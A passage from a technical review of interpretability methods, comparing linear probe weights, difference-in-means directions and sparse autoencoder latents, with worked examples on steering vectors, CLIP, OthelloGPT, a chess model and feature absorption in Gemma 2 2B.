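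The second number gets weight because it helps correct the first. Suppose the concept is basketball and both numbers also rise with the length of the text, which is unrelated to the label. A high first number could then mean that the text is about basketball or just that it is long. The second number is useless for detecting basketball by itself, but it varies with length, so the probe subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the first. The gap between the groups stays at 1, while the variance within them drops from 1 to 0.36. For normally distributed numbers, this raises AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88. The weight of −0.8 comes from this correction for length and doesn't mean that basketball lowers the second number.

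The irrelevant number can even get the larger weight. In an example by Haufe and colleagues, the group averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). The first number alone correlates with the labels at 0.83 and the second at 0.04, but the weighted score correlates at 0.92. The cosine between these weights and the difference in means is 0.45.

The cosine can be lower still, even when the numbers are uncorrelated. If the concept shifts two uncorrelated numbers by 10 and 1, and their variances are 100 and 1, each number separates the groups equally well. The best weights are then proportional to (0.1, 1), and their cosine with the shift is only 0.20. The filter and the pattern point in the same direction when $\Sigma$ only rescales $\Delta\mu$, as it does when all the numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rare for activations in a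 trained network.

A probe can be converted into a pattern by multiplying its weights by the covariance matrix:

$$a \propto \Sigma w$$

In the example, $\Sigma(1, -0.8) = (0.36, 0)$, which points along the first axis again. Haufe and colleagues prove a general version of this result for several filters at once. Sadeghi and Becker show that the conversion also works with the covariance of all examples together, so the covariance within each group isn't needed. The converted vector is the one to compare with a decoder direction.

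### How much the penalty changes the angle

A language model's covariance matrix has thousands of rows and columns, and with fewer examples than that it has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a constant to its diagonal:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A small penalty $\lambda$ keeps most of the correction for correlated noise, and a very large one leaves only the difference in means. In the basketball example, $\lambda = 1$ gives weights along (1, −0.4) and raises the cosine with the concept from 0.78 to 0.93. At $\lambda = 10$, the cosine exceeds 0.99. Two researchers studying the same concept in the same data could therefore report quite different cosines just because they chose different penalties.

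The same penalty can also have different effects in different models. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. A $\lambda$ of 1 would remove much of the correction in Llama and leave most of it in place in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker avoid this by expressing $\lambda$ as a multiple of the average variance, which would be sensible for anyone who reports cosines with probes.

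### Filters and patterns in trained networks

Image classifiers allow a direct test because researchers can insert a concept into a picture. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated artificial birds with exchangeable parts. This gave them pairs of images with and without the concept. They took the change in activation between the images in each pair as the true concept direction, then compared it with a linear classifier's weights and with the difference in means.

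The difference in means came closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, on all three collections, but the classifier's weights separated the examples better. Rescaling the activations before training improved the classifier's direction, though it remained further from the true direction than the difference in means. For the timestamp, some of the neurons with the largest classifier weights responded to other things in the image. The true direction is itself a difference between activations, so the comparison was likely to favor the difference in means. But it is the appropriate measure of what a concept adds, and the theory predicts that the classifier will separate the examples better.

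Probe weights and differences in means also diverge in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve 25 kinds of reasoning task step by step and saved the activations. They then inserted each activation into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the activation by whether that answer was correct. A logistic probe trained for each task predicted these labels on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

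They report that the weights of these probes did not in general point along the difference between the two groups' means, because a linear classifier also uses its weights to cancel noise. They therefore used group averages to build the directions for changing the model's answers. The two methods could have found the same thing even if the cosine between the weights and the difference in means is low. Multiplying the weights by $\Sigma$ first makes the comparison fairer. But a match after this step wouldn't confirm that either direction is right, because both come from the same labels and activations, and for an ideal discriminant they always match mathematically.

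One weakness of the difference in means is that it includes everything that differs between the two groups. If the basketball texts in the example were also longer than the others by half a standard deviation, the difference in means would be (1.4, 0.5) instead of (1, 0), and would reflect length as well as basketball. Using matched pairs removes the influence only of properties that both texts in a pair share.

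The better vector depends on the use. For detecting a concept, a well-trained filter should work better. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) argues for the pattern when the aim is to specify a concept, and reports that results on the Waterbirds collection of bird photographs improved steadily across a series of directions from filter to pattern. Sadeghi and Becker likewise found that the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing was.

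### Similar directions and similar firing

Comparing two filters with each other doesn't solve everything. If the activations hardly vary along some direction, a probe can have a large weight there without any visible effect on its scores. Two filters can then have a cosine near zero and still rank the inputs almost identically. A better comparison is the correlation between their scores on the same inputs, which for filters $u$ and $v$ is

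$$r=\frac{u^{\top}\Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^{\top}\Sigma u)(v^{\top}\Sigma v)}}$$

The correlation between two filters' scores can also be lower than the cosine between the filters. In the basketball example, the filters (1, 0) and (1, −0.8) have a cosine of 0.78, but their scores have a correlation of only 0.60 within each group.

Decoder directions are even less informative about when latents fire. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity of two latents' decoder directions and the correlation between their values place no limits on each other. Two latents can have identical decoder directions and uncorrelated values, or orthogonal decoder directions and perfectly correlated values, even in SAEs that reconstruct every activation exactly. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) adds that two latents with low cosine similarity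 to a third can together push the activation into the region where the third fires, so a search by cosine similarity would miss both.

When comparing a latent with a probe, it therefore makes sense to report both the angle between vectors of the same kind and the agreement on fresh inputs. Agreement also reflects the latent's threshold, which the angle leaves out. Absorption can lower agreement even when the directions match.

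### Writing a direction as a sum of latents

A concept may have no single matching latent and still be a combination of several. To find out, researchers try to write its direction $v$ as a weighted sum of decoder directions:

$$v \approx \sum_j c_j\, d_j$$

If a sum of a few latents with clear meanings is enough to reconstruct a direction, those latents explain what the direction contains. Much of the work on such decompositions concerns steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to push a model towards some behaviour. A steering vector is often a difference in means.

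The obvious method is to feed $v$ into the SAE and see which latents activate. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that the result is misleading. They built a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from pairs of multiple-choice answers given to Gemma 2 2B, and passed it through an SAE with 16,384 latents. The strongest latents were 4888, at 95.04, and 15603, at 36.34. When they passed in a vector of zeros, the same two latents were strongest, at 89.06 and 35.94. These two latents were also the strongest for all six other behaviours the researchers tried, including sycophancy and refusal.

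A steering vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so its dot products with the SAE's encoder directions are small and the encoder's offset $b_{\text{enc}}$ dominates the result. Stretching the vector to a normal length doesn't fix this, because the vector also lacks some components that ordinary activations have whatever the input. The SAE learns offsets to cancel those components. For latent 4888, activations normally have a large negative component, and the offset of about 86 brings the result close to zero. Subtracting one average from another removes that component from the steering vector, so nothing cancels the offset.

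Negative coefficients cause a second problem. Some latents are stronger on the negative prompts than on the positive ones, so they need negative coefficients in the difference between the two groups. Direct decomposition cannot show their contribution, because an SAE can only return latent values of zero or more. Among the 100 latents whose values differed most between the two groups, between 44 and 58 were stronger on the negative prompts, depending on the behaviour.

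An SAE can also replace a relevant feature with a misleading one. Latent 14004 fired strongly on the negative corrigibility prompts, so it should have a negative coefficient in the steering vector. The SAE gave it a value of zero and instead activated latent 3517, which rarely fired on either kind of prompt. The two latents have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so subtracting one is similar to adding the other. A researcher who relied on the description of latent 3517 would have misinterpreted the steering vector.

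As a remedy, Mayne and colleagues suggested running the SAE on the positive and the negative activations separately and subtracting the latent values afterwards:

$$\hat{x}^{+}-\hat{x}^{-}=W_{\text{dec}}\,(z^{+}-z^{-})$$

The decoder's offset cancels, the SAE receives only ordinary activations, and the difference $z^{+}-z^{-}$ can be negative. However, the result includes the reconstruction errors of both runs. Testing this method was left to later work.

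Another option is to bypass the encoder and search for the coefficients directly. *Line of Sight* (2025) did this for concept vectors in a model that handles images and text, using an optimiser that rewards a high cosine with the original vector and penalises each latent used. The number of latents needed then measures how well the dictionary contains the concept. This avoids the problem with the offset, but if the coefficients can be negative, it still doesn't determine whether to choose "less of 14004" or "more of 3517".

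*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a new SAE on steering vectors, so that they are no longer unusual inputs, and leaves out the decoder's offset. The SAE can still only combine its dictionary directions with non-negative coefficients, so it needs a separate direction to represent a decrease in a property.

A steering vector may have no single correct decomposition. Mayne and colleagues point out that its effect could depend on the activation it is added to. Where latent 14004 is already active, adding the vector may reduce that latent's activation, and where latent 14004 is inactive, the same vector may activate latent 3517. A description of the vector would then hold only for a certain range of inputs.

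Probe weights need more care than steering vectors because they form a filter, whereas decoder directions are patterns. One can first convert the weights to a pattern with $\Sigma$, or train the probe on latent values instead, as in k-sparse probing. But the weights of a probe trained on latents are still a filter. If one latent fires for basketball and for long texts, and another for long texts only, a basketball probe will give the second a negative weight and so count a length latent among its "relevant latents". Haufe and colleagues note that nonzero weights on two channels show only that at least one of them carries the signal. The average difference in each latent's value between the two groups is a safer guide to what accompanies the label, and it is also what the subtraction remedy for steering vectors produces.

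### One concept with separate directions for images and text

The differences described so far came from how researchers measured a concept that had a single pattern. In models that process images and text together, a concept can have two patterns. In CLIP, for example, "baseball" can have one direction for pictures and another for captions, even though the model places both in the same vector space.

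*Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CLIP and three related models, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. The researchers trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors, then ran both on COCO images and their captions. If an image latent and a text latent tended to be active on the same pairs, they treated the two as probable counterparts and compared their decoder directions. Counterparts with more strongly correlated activations pointed in more similar directions, but even those with correlations of 0.8 or more had clearly different directions in all four models.

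In CLIP, for example, an image latent and a text latent for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine of 0.58. For a pair that responded to policemen, the cosine was 0.50. Some of the difference in direction may arise because each SAE only estimates its directions, and because two latents that fire together may stand for slightly different things. A caption about baseball mentions the game, while the picture also shows grass and uniforms. Comparing two SAEs trained on separate halves of the images would show how much difference to expect from estimation alone.

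If the difference is real, a probe trained on captions could have a cosine of about 0.6 with a latent found in photographs even if both are correct patterns. Lee, Kwon and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on images and text together, with enough latents and very sparse concepts, reconstructs best when it uses separate latents for the image and text directions. In a labelled set that is half images and half captions, neither latent could then have a recall above about 0.5, although the two together might match the label well.

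If one latent has to represent both directions, the best compromise lies halfway between them. For directions with a cosine of $\rho$, this loses $(1-\rho)/2$ of the concept's squared strength, which would be 21% for the baseball pair. Lee, Kwon and colleagues instead keep the two SAEs separate and pair up their latents afterwards by correlation. When they used CLIP's latent values to find the right caption for a picture, the paired SAEs ranked it first in 16.0% of cases, compared with 6.1% for a single shared SAE and 7.1% for the better of two methods that align the latents during training. The paired SAEs had about the same reconstruction error as the shared SAE.

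## Othello and chess models, where the board supplies the labels

A program can replay the moves of a board game and list exactly what stands on each square. Annotator error therefore can't explain a disagreement between a latent, a probe and a label, whereas it might if they disagreed about a photograph.

Most of the studies use OthelloGPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, which flips the trapped discs to the player's colour. Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists such as "D3, E3", with no information about the rules or the board. It still predicts legal moves almost perfectly, and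 there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

### Probes that recover the board

Li and colleagues labelled each square as black, white or empty, and needed a nonlinear probe to read these labels from the activations. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty from the point of view of the player to move, so a black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. With these labels, linear probes reached high accuracy by layer 4. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) also found that linear probes recovered the board almost perfectly in the deeper layers.

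There is also some evidence that the model uses this information. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that edit the activations until the probe's output is a different board. The model then predicts moves that are legal on the edited board.

There are 192 concepts to look for in OthelloGPT, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. The labels are exact, and linear probes are known to recover most of the concepts.

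### Nine latents for 180 square-states

In 2024, Robert Huben tested whether an SAE would find these concepts without labels. He trained his own OthelloGPT with the standard architecture but on only 640,000 games. Its error rate in predicting legal moves was 5%, compared with 0.01% for the original model by Li and colleagues.

Huben trained a probe for each square on the activations after layer 6, leaving out the first and last few moves of each game. The probes misclassified 10% of the squares, compared with about 0.5% for the best published probes. To get one direction for each square-state, he took the probe's direction for that state and subtracted the average of the other two. Of the 192 directions, 180 had an AUROC above 0.9. The other 12 were for the four central squares, which already hold discs when the game starts. He also used 0.9 as the threshold for latents, a choice he called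 semi-arbitrary.

His SAE had 1,024 latents, an L1 penalty and tied weights, so each latent used the same vector to encode and decode. About 122 latents were active for each position. Representing the board with one latent per square-state would take only 64 active latents, one for each square, so the SAE had enough active latents to do this.

Only 9 latents passed the threshold, and all of them distinguished empty squares from filled ones. The best latent for the owner of a disc had an AUROC of 0.86, for a corner square, and the best away from the corners had 0.83. Empty squares and corner discs are easy cases because the model doesn't need to keep track of flips. A square is empty until someone plays there, and a corner disc can never change colour. Huben repeated the training with ten random seeds, and the SAEs kept finding the corners and the ring of squares around the centre.

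After readers criticised the choice of layer and the tied weights, Huben trained SAEs on earlier layers and with separate encoder and decoder directions. This raised the count from 9 to 33 out of 180. Most of the gain seems to have come from changing the layer, since untying the weights made only a small difference. The SAEs still had almost no latents for the ring of squares between the inner ring and the edge.

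The weakness of Huben's model probably doesn't explain the result. Another group trained SAEs on the original OthelloGPT at layer 6 and reported very similar findings, but had not written them up.

The threshold is a more serious issue, because it rules out latents that are reliable but narrow. Suppose a latent never fires wrongly but fires on only a share $r$ of the positive examples. It ranks that share above every negative and ties on the rest, so

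$$\text{AUROC} = r + \frac{1-r}{2} = \frac{1+r}{2}$$

A latent must fire on at least 80% of the positives to score 0.9. One that responds to a disc only when the disc is part of a certain pattern might fire on 20% of them and score 0.6, even if it never fires when the disc is absent. Huben found a latent that may be of this kind, which fired strongly when F2 to F6 were all white and more weakly when E2 to E6 were.

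### Missing concepts or different units

OthelloGPT seemed to have a set of concepts that people understand, and the SAE missed most of them, even though some of its other latents were interpretable. Huben saw this as a warning that the same could happen unnoticed with a larger model.

Critics replied that the model's units need not match the ones researchers choose. OthelloGPT learns to predict legal moves, and legality depends on lines of discs, so a pattern across several squares could be a more natural unit than a single square. The sparsity penalty might also favour latents for combinations of squares, even if the model represents each square separately.

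If legality is the natural unit, there should be latents for legal moves. Huben found several candidates, but on closer inspection they were latents for empty squares. They predicted legal moves fairly well only because a move onto an empty square is often legal.

Probes can read 192 states separately even if the model doesn't store 192 separate things, so their success doesn't settle the dispute. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, treat the square and the colour as distinct concepts. Their probe builds the direction for each square-state from one vector for the square and another for its state. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained a probe of this type with 58% as many parameters as a set of separate linear probes. It was 99.20% accurate, compared with 99.37% for the separate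 probes. An SAE cannot share parts between latents in this way, because each latent adds one fixed vector.

The critics' view can be tested. If latents represent combinations of squares, several of them together should reveal the board even when no single latent matches a square.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, using OthelloGPT and a chess model with the same architecture. The chess model learned from 16 million human games in standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and 99.8% of its moves are legal. For each model, the researchers trained over 500 SAEs with 4,096 or 8,192 latents on the activations after layer 6. The Othello labels covered two kinds of disc on 64 squares, for 128 properties, and the chess labels covered 12 kinds of piece on 64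 squares, for 768.

Their first measure, coverage, is the best-F1 matching described earlier, averaged over a set of properties $G$:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\;\max_{t}\,\max_{i}\;F_1(\phi_{i,t};\,g)$$

Here $\phi_{i,t}$ is 1 when latent $i$ exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum value and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried ten values of $t$ between 0 and 0.9, and the best was usually 0.2 or less.

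Their second measure, board reconstruction, lets latents work together. On 1,000 games, the researchers record every property that a latent predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they mark a property as present if any of its recorded latents fires:

$$\hat{g}(x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \phi_{i,t}(x)=1 \text{ for any latent } i \text{ with precision} \ge 0.95 \text{ for } g\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

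They then compute the F1 score of each predicted board and average over all positions. This method joins latents by OR, as in the coalitions of Klotz and colleagues, but with no limit on the number of latents. One latent can also count towards several properties. For example, a latent for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" is precise for both pieces, though it misses most of the boards where only one of them is present.

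The two measures can therefore differ widely. If four latents each detect a different quarter of the knights on f3 without error, the coverage for this property is only 0.40, but the reconstruction is perfect.

A latent's precision for a piece can also depend on how strongly the latent is active. When one latent in a chess SAE was active at all, a white knight stood on f3 in 98% of cases and a black bishop on g4 in 79%. When the latent was above half its maximum value, the bishop was on g4 in 98% of cases.

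The best scores for the contents of squares were:

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Single latents matched single squares poorly, but groups of latents recovered most of the board, as the critics had predicted. Much of the information that Huben's test missed may therefore also have been in his SAEs, spread over latents with low recall. Because the probes still recovered more, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't capture everything in the activations. The gap may partly reflect their rule, which ignores latents just below 95% precision and discards how strongly each latent responds. They acknowledge that a different rule could give qualitatively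 different results.

The Othello coverage scores may be too low. Cao and colleagues found that the published evaluation code scores only the 128 properties that involve discs but divides the total by 192, which caps coverage at 0.667. If the 2024 figures were calculated this way, the SAE's 0.52 corresponds to about 0.78 on a full scale and the untrained model's 0.27 to about 0.41, so single latents would match squares much better than the scores in the table indicate. For chess, a separate breakdown by Karvonen and colleagues gives lower best scores for the contents of squares, with 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

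### Chess concepts beyond single squares

Karvonen and colleagues also tested chess properties that depend on how the pieces relate to each other. These scores are only informative next to those of an untrained model:

| Property | Probe F1 | SAE reconstruction | SAE coverage | SAE coverage, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| En passant capture is available | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
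| Player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin on the board | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The high score for the queen means little, because an SAE on an untrained model does almost as well. Most players still have their queen early in the game, so the move number is a good predictor of whether a player has one. The coverage of 0.54 for giving check is also barely above the baseline.

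En passant is a more convincing match. This pawn capture is legal only immediately after an opposing pawn advances two squares and lands beside one's own. The latent, the probe and the labels agree closely, and the untrained model scores near zero.

The probe is also weak for forks, where one piece attacks several valuable ones, and for pins. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the chess model doesn't represent these properties linearly, and may not represent them at all. In that case, a low SAE score isn't evidence that the SAE missed a concept.

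Even when the labels are exact, a shortcut can raise an SAE's score. Karvonen and colleagues excluded chess pieces still on their starting squares because a token's position in the game record predicts many of them. When these pieces were included, the reconstruction score of an SAE on the first layer rose from 0.01 to 0.52, even though that layer's activations contain very little information about the board.

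### Why the layer matters

Huben's count rose when he moved to earlier layers, although probes predict the board state more accurately in later layers. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs and probes across all eight layers of an OthelloGPT. When they mapped the SAE latents onto the board, they saw clear patterns, with edges and corners in layer 1 and more activity in the centre in later layers. The maps for the probes looked more scattered. They favoured SAEs, concluding that SAEs reveal more distinct features while probes mainly find good predictors of the labels.

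The comparison doesn't support this conclusion well, because the two sets of maps measure different things. For the SAEs, Du and colleagues counted how often each square appeared among the top latents with an AUROC above 0.7, over ten seeds. For the probes, they counted the model's neurons whose weights had a cosine above 0.2 with the probe for "my colour". This second map shows how individual neurons relate to a probe, so it may look scattered even if the probe classifies every square perfectly. An AUROC threshold of 0.7 is also much easier to pass than Huben's 0.9.

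Du and colleagues also report latents for stable discs, which can never be flipped again. One latent predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.95 on a corner square, and with scores falling from 0.91 to 0.85 along the adjoining edge. But every corner disc is stable, so a latent that only detects an occupied corner would predict stability well there and probably on neighbouring squares too. They concede that the latents may represent corners and edges instead of stability, and that the results varied between two seeds. The probes classified squares only as empty, own or enemy, so there was no stability probe for comparison.

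Zhang's master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (March 2026), measured how many latents the labels could explain, whereas coverage measures how many labels have a matching latent. The thesis studied a six-layer model trained on random games of 6×6 Othello. Zhang wrote about 700 yes-or-no properties, including who owns each square, which discs the last move flipped and which squares the players had used recently. For each latent, he fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these properties, to predict when the latent fires.

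Zhang did this for SAEs and for transcoders, which are similar networks that imitate what one block of the model computes instead of rebuilding its activations. He trained both to preserve the model's predictions, and the accuracy for legal moves stayed within about 0.3 percentage points of the original. The table shows the share of latents whose tree exceeded each F1 score:

| Layer | SAE, F1 above 0.99 | SAE, F1 above 0.90 | Transcoder, F1 above 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 above 0.90 |
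|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 50.2% | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 28.2% | 61.1% | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 20.7% | 63.8% | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 15.4% | 63.5% | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 59.1% | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 43.3% | 1.8% | 70.8% |

The accuracy of linear probes for the board rose from 79.0% at layer 0 to 98.0% at layer 4, then dipped to 96.8%. The board therefore becomes easier to read while fewer latents have a near-perfect description. This fits the idea that later layers combine facts about squares into patterns that help predict legal moves. It also fits Huben's results, since many of the simplest latents only indicate that nobody has played on a certain square yet, which usually means the square is empty.

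The trend is less clear at the lower threshold, where the share of SAE latents with an F1 score above 0.90 rises until layer 2 and falls well below its starting point only in the last layer. Many of the decision trees in the last layer are too deep and complicated for a person to follow, so a fairly high F1 score doesn't guarantee that a latent is easy to understand. Zhang estimates that 13 to 20% of latents have no suitable property in the list, and considers this a bigger obstacle than the limits of a single decision tree. A better list might therefore explain many more latents without any change to the model or the SAE.

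### How much depends on the SAE

Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE on the original OthelloGPT, all at layer 5 and with 8,192 latents. They chose versions with similar sparsity, between 184 and 260 active latents per position, but the board-reconstruction score still ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Because the model was the same throughout, a low score reflects the SAE as much as the model's units. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because five of the SAEs came from the 2024 study and used activations on a different scale from the other three.

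They also looked at legality, which is closer to what the model learns to predict. A supervised linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. Another detector needs no examples of illegal moves and is based on how far the activation shifts from one move to the next. It reached 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the latents of a Gated SAE, still far below the supervised probe.

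When pieces are labeled as mine or yours, the contents of single squares are clearly readable in OthelloGPT, and edits based on them change the model's moves, so the claim that it doesn't represent single squares goes too far. The best SAEs retain most of the board in groups of latents, so Huben's original result doesn't show that SAEs lose it. We don't yet know whether those groups reflect the model's own units or the way SAEs are trained. In either case, a probe and an SAE can contain much the same information even when hardly any latent matches a label.

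### Why text is harder

Board reconstruction works because a short list of properties describes the whole board. Text has no such list, so researchers cannot calculate what share of a language model's information the latents recover. Karvonen and colleagues note that their measures apply only to chess and Othello, and that the properties they chose may have left out important concepts.

Labels for text are also harder to produce automatically. A program can tell whether a knight is on f3, but a search for the word "lead" will mix up the metal and the verb. Shortcuts are harder to spot as well. In chess, the researchers could easily exclude pieces on their starting squares once they noticed the problem, but a label such as "political" may correlate with many properties of a text that no one has thought to check.

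How a label is defined can matter as much as whether it is accurate. On the 6×6 board, Zhang's linear probes reached 98.0% for mine, yours and empty, but at most 75.5% for black, white and empty, although both sets of labels were completely correct. In Othello, researchers could find the better labels by switching from disc color to the player's point of view. A concept such as honesty or politeness has many possible definitions, and there is no board to help determine which one the model uses.

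## How sparse training splits, absorbs and merges labelled concepts

A latent can miss a concept even when the labels are correct and the model represents the concept as a single direction, because the set of latents that minimizes the training objective often doesn't match the labels.

### Why the objective rewards absorption

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" by perpendicular unit vectors $p$ and $c$. The activation for "short" then contains $p + c$, while the activations for other S-words contain $p$ without $c$.

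The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction. Both latents fire on "short" with a value of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. Another dictionary keeps the latent for $p$ but points the second latent along $p + c$. Only the second latent then fires on "short". Its decoder direction has unit length, so it needs a value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ to rebuild the same activation. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second has a lower penalty. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and proved that the training objective favours it.

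The general latent must not fire on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would contain $p$ twice. Its encoder points along $p - c$, which prevents this because $(p-c)\cdot(p+c) = 0$. The latent still fires normally on the other S-words.

In this example, a perfect probe for "starts with S" points along $p$. The latent for "short" and the general latent's encoder direction each have a cosine of 0.71 with the probe. The general latent's decoder direction is exactly $p$, so someone who compared only decoder directions would find a perfect match and miss that the latent doesn't fire on "short". If "short" makes up a tenth of all S-words, the general latent's recall drops to 90%, while its precision stays at 100%. Ten absorbed words that each make up 5% of the S-words would cut recall to 50%.

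The proof follows a path between the two dictionaries. A number $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), the general latent reads along $p - \delta c$, and the specific latent writes along $c + \delta p$. If decoder directions have unit length, the L1 cost on "short" is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls all the way from 2 to 1.41. (Chanin and colleagues let the specific latent's decoder direction grow longer, so in their version the cost falls from 2 to 1.) The reconstruction is exact at every point on the path, and the cost on other words doesn't change. Training therefore has a reason to move towards full absorption however rare "short" is.

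TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption still helps them because it frees one of the $k$ active slots for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a BatchTopK SAE on artificial activations.

The main artificial test used four directions in a 50-dimensional space. When the four concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When one could occur only together with another, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two concepts. The general concept's latent doesn't always switch off completely. In a version where the strength of the general concept varied, its latent was 1.00 when the concept occurred alone and 0.22 when the specific concept was also present. When the general concept was weaker, at 0.75, the latent switched off. With any firing threshold above 0.22, all of these weak responses would count as misses.

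### The first-letter study

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letter of a word as the label. A program can check this label exactly, and researchers can prompt the model for it. Each prompt listed a few words, such as "tartan" and "mirth", with their first letters, then a final word, such as "dog", without its letter. They trained a logistic probe for each of the 26 letters on the activations at the final word. They compared these probes with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. For each letter, they chose the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Choosing the latent with a one-latent probe instead gave nearly the same results.

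No SAE matched the probes' F1 score. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents, and the reverse in SAEs with many. On average, the best F1 scores came with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. But the best number varied by letter, and for a rare letter like Z it was the lowest tested.

In one layer 3 SAE, latent 6510 detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most S-words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could name its first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its cosine with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so added a similar amount of the S direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero sharply reduced the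 model's preference for the letter S, and no other latent had a comparable effect. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, setting the latent to zero made little difference, so the model had been using the latent's S information to answer.

The cosine of 0.12 is much lower than the 0.71 in the worked example, probably because a real latent for "short" also represents the meaning of the word and much else. A search for latents that point towards the probe could easily miss it. Reading the texts on which a latent fires most strongly, the usual way to interpret one, could also miss it, because those texts don't include the words on which the latent should have fired.

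To count such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Find the latents for a letter with a k-sparse probe, adding a latent as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words on which all of these latents are silent but the dense probe is right.
3. For each word, estimate how setting each latent to zero would change the model's score for the correct letter, measured against its average score for the wrong letters.
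4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. The cosine condition adds little evidence of absorption, since its threshold of 0.025 is barely above the typical cosine similarity between two random directions in Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and colleagues use it only to save computing time, and the evidence for absorption comes from step 3.

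Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones and some trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. It varied widely between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers. The true rates are probably higher, because the procedure misses cases where the general latent still fires weakly or where two or more latents absorb the letter together. The procedure also stops working after layer 17. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the activation at the word itself has little effect.

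### Splitting and recombination in larger dictionaries

The same study also found that some letters were split across several latents. An SAE on the first layer had one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Adding the second latent to a sparse probe raised the F1 score by about 0.08, whereas a second latent made almost no difference for the letter N. Splitting became more common as the number of active latents fell. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses these tests for splitting and absorption, and counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4.

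A split like this does little harm, because both latents are easy to describe and a coalition of the two recovers the label. Absorption is harder to repair with a coalition. The latent for "short" would be a precise member of a coalition for S, but it would add only one word, and a person who read its description would have no reason to include it.

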